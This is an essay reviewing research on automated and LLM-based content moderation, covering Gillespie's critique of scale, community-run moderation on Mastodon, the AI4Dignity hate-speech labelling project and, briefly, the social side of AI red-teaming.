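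Gorwa and colleagues fear that the better automated moderation works, the less people will question the judgments behind it. They compare it to spam filtering, which also depends on judgments about what is unwanted but works well enough that hardly anyone argues about the definition. Facebook already claimed to remove 99.6% of terrorist propaganda before anyone reported it, but its figures covered only ISIS and al-Qaeda and left aside the contested question of who counts as a terrorist. Some of the Meta employees who spoke to the *Guardian* raised a similar concern, suggesting that opaque AI can obscure contentious decisions. Meta denies any political bias.

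Opacity makes such decisions harder to contest. In 2020, Gorwa and colleagues pointed out that users could seldom tell whether software had played a part in a removal, and that companies kept their databases of banned material closed even to vetted researchers. LLMs could help, since they can explain a decision in ordinary language. But Wisniak warns that nobody may know how the model reached the decision, especially not a platform that licenses the model from another company. A user might not know which of the two companies to appeal to.

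Gillespie's objection to automating moderation is weaker, though, for most of the work that AI is replacing. Contractors did that work with a few seconds per post, a rulebook and no context, which left little room for the careful weighing of values he had in mind. Handing the job to an LLM therefore gives up little human deliberation, and the public could at least read and dispute the written policy that the model follows, if the platform published it. His objection is much stronger against letting software write the rules, settle the hardest cases or decide final appeals.

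Meta divides the work in roughly that way. Its experts write the policies, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and inform the police when the law requires it. But the division isn't entirely clean, because reviewers also supply the experts with cases that a rule didn't anticipate. According to heise online, Meta also trained its LLMs partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. With fewer reviewers, Meta will have fewer such decisions to train on.

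Users have tended to trust automated moderation less than human moderation. Matthew Katsaros, now at Yale Law School, drew this conclusion from several studies published since 2022, not all of which involved LLMs. His team found that people rated LLMs below humans as moderators, but that LLMs could build trust by explaining decisions and guiding users through the rules. Wisniak also sees the most promise in such uses, including personalised notices and help with appeals.

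Distrust doesn't prove that a decision was wrong, and it may fade as people get used to the technology. But people who distrust a decision need a way to challenge it. Meta promises that a person will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Users can also appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta didn't promise in its March announcements that a person will hear those appeals.

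## How scholars have used and extended the argument

The abstract of Gillespie's commentary doesn't propose an alternative to automated moderation, but some scholars who cite the commentary do. In *From Scalability to Subsidiarity in Addressing Online Harm*, Hasinoff and Schneider (2022) quote it as suggesting, "Maybe we should not automate." They trace the problem to scalability, because a platform designed to scale will automate wherever it can and apply one set of rules to everyone.

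Schneider and Hasinoff's alternative is subsidiarity, the principle that local groups keep real autonomy within a larger system and higher levels decide only what they must. The idea comes from early Calvinist theology and Catholic social teaching. In *Mastodon Isn't Just A Replacement For Twitter*, they compare it to a town that runs its own library and schools but has to meet state or federal standards.

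Mastodon is software for Twitter-like communities. Each community runs on its own server with its own rules, but users on different servers can still talk to one another, much as people with different email providers can. Schneider co-founded one such server, Social.coop, in 2017, so he has a stake in the model he describes. Social.coop's members vote on policies, and their dues fund the committee that handles conflicts.

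### One harassment case under two systems

Suppose a man in an online gardening group answers everything a woman writes there with jokes about her accent, and his friends start joining in. Under uniform rules, she reports the comments, and software or a contractor checks each one against the platform's harassment policy. Most are mild when read alone, so they stay up. One contains a slur, so the platform deletes it and suspends its author for a week, but the mockery resumes in more careful wording.

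Under the local approach, the group would first ask the woman what she needs. Members who had read the whole thread could see the pattern, support her and restate the values the jokes violated. If the man was willing, they would help him understand what he had done and take responsibility for it. Hasinoff and Schneider borrow this procedure from restorative and transformative justice, which try to understand, prevent and repair harm instead of just punishing the person who caused it.

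The woman may not want any of this. Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2021), in *Drawing From Justice Theories to Support Targets of Online Harassment*, surveyed 573 people in the United States and found that they favoured bans, removals and apologies but disliked mediation. That counts against making restorative procedures the default, but not against local control, since subsidiarity would still let a gardening group choose a ban over mediation.

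A woman harassed on Mastodon is in a much worse position if the man harassing her runs the server. Other servers can cut their links with an abusive one, as many did with the right-wing network Gab, but this protects only their own users. Someone harassed inside Gab still has to leave. A badly run town library answers to the state, but no equivalent authority on Mastodon can overrule a server's owner. Schneider and Hasinoff concede that many servers seem to be run from the top by whoever had the technical skill to set them up.

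Local moderation also takes a lot of work. Xiao, Cheshire and Salehi (2022), in *Sensemaking, Support, Safety, Retribution, Transformation*, found that meeting the needs of adolescents harmed online usually takes several people, some of them offline. A classifier can process another thousand complaints for little extra money, but every conversation needs its own willing participants. Schneider and Hasinoff want public investment, philanthropy and loans to help communities get started, with members' dues repaying the loans. They also noticed that most people leaving Twitter in late 2022 were joining a few popular Mastodon servers, which then had a large platform's problems without its moderation budget.

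### A similar argument from a different source

*Against Scale* (2020), by Alex Hanna and Tina Park, does not cite Gillespie, although Hasinoff and Schneider's comment that Hanna and Park "go further" than he does might suggest that it builds on his work. Hanna and Park take their definition of scalability from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, whom Hasinoff and Schneider also use, and model their critique on Lilly Irani's work on "design thinking".

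Hanna, then at Google, and Park, an independent researcher, object to what they call scale thinking, which has three tenets:

1. Scalability is morally good, so a solution that doesn't scale is wasteful or worse.
2. Designing a scalable system requires quantification.
3. A system becomes scalable when its designers identify its measurable core elements and manipulate them.

The first tenet explains why companies can treat growth as a duty. The other two lead designers to assume that users are much alike, which disadvantages those who aren't. A flag that turns "Ugh! That's terrible!" into a category and a time code is a good example of what Hanna and Park mean, though they don't discuss moderation.

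Their alternative is mutual aid, in which people take responsibility for one another's needs and try to change the conditions that created those needs. During the pandemic, volunteers in the Brooklyn network Bed-Stuy Strong delivered food and money to neighbours. The network's developers looked for tools that would show how recipients differed, such as who was elderly or had a weakened immune system, rather than build a system for rapid expansion. They expected that someone who volunteered one week might need help the next.

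Hanna and Park admit that wanting to reach as many people as possible is reasonable. A network that declines to expand leaves some people without help, and it also depends on unpaid time. For people whom a network itself mistreats, Hanna and Park repeat the legal scholar Dean Spade's question about whether a tactic leaves out an especially marginalised group. The question is a good one, but they offer no procedure for a person who has been left out. Moderators also face people who are trying to hurt others, which is rarely the main difficulty for a network that delivers groceries.

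### Ethical scaling

Udupa, Maronikolakis and colleagues (2022) draw on the commentary in more detail in *Ethical Scaling for Content Moderation*. They quote Gillespie as calling the claim that moderation at scale requires AI "a discursive justification for putting certain specific articulations into place". Gillespie takes the term "articulation" from the communication scholar Jennifer Slack. An articulation joins separate parts so that they work as one, as an elbow does. In his example, companies hire more moderators to produce training data, then use the data to replace the moderators with AI. He adds that the claim that scale requires AI also pushes aside other approaches and any deeper questioning of growth.

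Part of the sequence Gillespie describes has since happened. Meta trained its language models partly on its reviewers' decisions and is now cutting back on reviewers. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) lists labelling training data among the main jobs left to human moderators. Neither fact shows that companies intended to replace people when they hired them, though Gillespie's wording implies they did.

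Udupa and colleagues accept that moderation has to scale, but want the people targeted by hateful speech to help design it. In their project, AI4Dignity, independent fact-checkers from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya collected more than 20,000 passages from social media. They labelled each passage as derogatory (demeaning but acceptable to leave up), exclusionary (shutting out a group) or dangerous (carrying an imminent risk of violence). A second fact-checker from the same country then labelled half the passages again. The fact-checkers later met the AI developers to examine the labels and the models trained on them.

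These discussions revealed meanings that an outsider would miss. One Indian fact-checker thought the Hindi phrase "ke naam par" ("in the name of") was harmless nationalist rhetoric. Another explained that people use it to insult the lowest castes, by implying that members of those castes claim jobs and university places in their caste's name. The Kenyan team pointed out that "ethnic minorities" was the wrong category for their country, where most ethnic abuse involves large groups such as the Kikuyu and Kalenjin. The organisers added a category, and the team relabelled over half its passages.

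Even so, the fact-checkers often disagreed about the labels. Their agreement averaged 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Other hate speech projects have reported similar scores. This is a problem for any model, however capable, because it has no single right answer to learn when two informed people from the same country choose different labels. Udupa and colleagues say people agreed fairly easily on which kinds of speech should be removed, but they prescribe demotion for exclusionary speech in one part of their paper and removal in another.

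In 2021 the team also tested Perspective, the Google tool that rated "Arabs" as toxic, on 17,957 passages. Exclusionary passages in Brazilian Portuguese averaged 84 out of 100 for severe toxicity, while those in Kenyan English averaged 14. In German, the tool gave high scores to borrowed English phrases such as "shithole countries" but missed some calmly argued attacks on foreigners and Muslims. All the passages were extreme speech, so the test shows what Perspective missed but not how often it would flag innocent posts. It also predates the use of LLMs for moderation.

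In a second test, the researchers searched Twitter for 70 passages from each country. They found 13 of the German ones, 24 of the Kenyan, 36 of the Indian and 44 of the Brazilian. They read the low German figure as a sign of stricter regulation and better-funded moderation, but they can't establish that from this test. Many passages came from other platforms and may never have been on Twitter, and under the project's definitions, Twitter didn't need to remove the derogatory ones. The comparison between languages within Kenya is more informative. The team found 15 of the 31 passages that were at least partly in Swahili, but only 9 of the 39 in English.

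Udupa and colleagues concluded that existing machine learning had little chance of keeping pace with hateful language. They first called keeping pace a "near impossibility" and, in a 2023 journal version, wrote of "severe limitations". They still want software to remove plainly violent images so that moderators don't have to see them, and they want companies to spread their resources more evenly. They cite a *New York Times* report that 87% of Facebook's budget for time spent classifying misinformation went to the United States, though North Americans made up 10% of its daily users. Facebook called the figures incomplete.

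They describe their method as "time intensive and exhausting", and it relies on fact-checkers who were already overworked. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever picks the participants. One Indian fact-checker asked whether right-wingers in Kerala, who are outnumbered there and often attacked online by communists, counted as a protected minority. The organisers said no, because of the dehumanising language that right-wing groups spread. Many people would agree with that answer, but it gives less protection to someone who is abused merely for belonging to such a group.

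The project also gives reason to doubt that local groups are safer. In India, political parties place their own people in WhatsApp groups of relatives, neighbours and colleagues, where members believe and pass on hateful messages partly because they trust the sender. Udupa and colleagues call AI "insignificant" against this kind of circulation. Leaving moderation to the group wouldn't stop it either if its members are the ones sharing the messages.

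### What gets lost in citation

In *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics*, Wen, Crowe and colleagues (2024) credit Gillespie with arguing in his 2020 commentary that AI should assist human moderators rather than replace them. They quote him as writing that judgments with the power to ban a user "should only be made by humans".

The summary fits the doubts about context and judgment that Gillespie expressed in 2018, but it leaves out the criticism of growth that Udupa and colleagues quote from the same commentary. It keeps only advice on how to divide work between software and staff, which a company could follow without reconsidering its size or business model.

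Systems meant to assist moderators can also automate much of their work. Wen and colleagues say that no decision about a user should be made without a person, but in the workflow they propose, an LLM reads everything and people see only what it flags, so no one checks the messages it passes. They also write that LLMs could replace human moderators in reviewing routine posts. Their best model, GPT-4o, missed only about 0.3% of sensitive messages, but it only had to distinguish cheerful conversations from messages collected on mental health counselling sites. That is much easier than deciding whether a post breaks a disputed rule.

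### Gillespie's work after the commentary

Gillespie later widened the meaning of moderation. In the October 2020 research agenda he wrote with colleagues, he warns against treating Facebook as a stand-in for all platforms, since dating sites, multiplayer games, payment services and web hosts moderate too. A political provocateur might rely on YouTube for an audience, PayPal for payments and another company to sell T-shirts. Losing the T-shirt seller would hardly silence the provocateur, but Gillespie thinks losing every service at once starts to resemble censorship. Local control is therefore limited, because a community that writes its own rules still needs a web host and perhaps a place in Apple's App Store.

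Aram Sinnreich, one of Gillespie's co-authors, is far more hostile to automation. In "Democracy cannot survive algorithmic content moderation", his contribution to the agenda, he argues that people who accept automatic rule on platforms will more readily accept autocracy in government. He doesn't test that prediction, and it shouldn't be attributed to Gillespie, since each contributor signed a separate piece.

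Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, examines posts that platforms leave up but show to fewer people. YouTube's software first picks a few hundred videos that might suit a user and then ranks them. The company can keep a dubious video out of the first selection, rank it lower, or do either for only some users. To find such videos, YouTube trained a classifier on ratings by thousands of workers paid per task. Facebook appears to use its existing classifiers, removing the highest-scoring posts and demoting those just below. Gillespie relied partly on off-the-record conversations with a dozen or more employees of five platforms, but the details he reports come from published evidence.

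Gillespie doesn't reject demoting posts. He writes that it "may be the most mature step platforms have yet taken", because it recognises that recommendations amplify some posts over others. He worries that nobody can see it happening. People can tell when a video has been deleted, but the maker of a demoted one notices only a small audience and can't know how large it would otherwise have been. He also expects demotion to harm marginalised groups more. "Maybe we should not automate" is little help here, because people could never rank videos individually for every user, so the choice is about what the software should favour and who gets to check it.

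Gillespie then turned to red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the weakness. He wrote *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) with three co-authors. All four work at Microsoft, though they say they used no internal information. They see companies repeating the early history of moderation by deciding privately what counts as harm and beginning to pass the work to outside contractors. Anthropic, for example, enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4, but most came from cybersecurity or trust and safety. Gillespie and his co-authors want researchers to study whose values guide the tests and how the work affects the people who do it.

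There is little evidence that the 2020 commentary influenced work on red-teaming, which matters to AI governance. In October 2023 a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers of models that posed serious risks to share their test results with the government. The red-teaming essay appears to cite two other works by Gillespie. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) cites his 2018 book and a later article, *Generative AI and the Politics of Visibility*, but apparently not the commentary. Hasinoff and Schneider, Udupa and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues do cite the commentary, all in work on moderating what people post.
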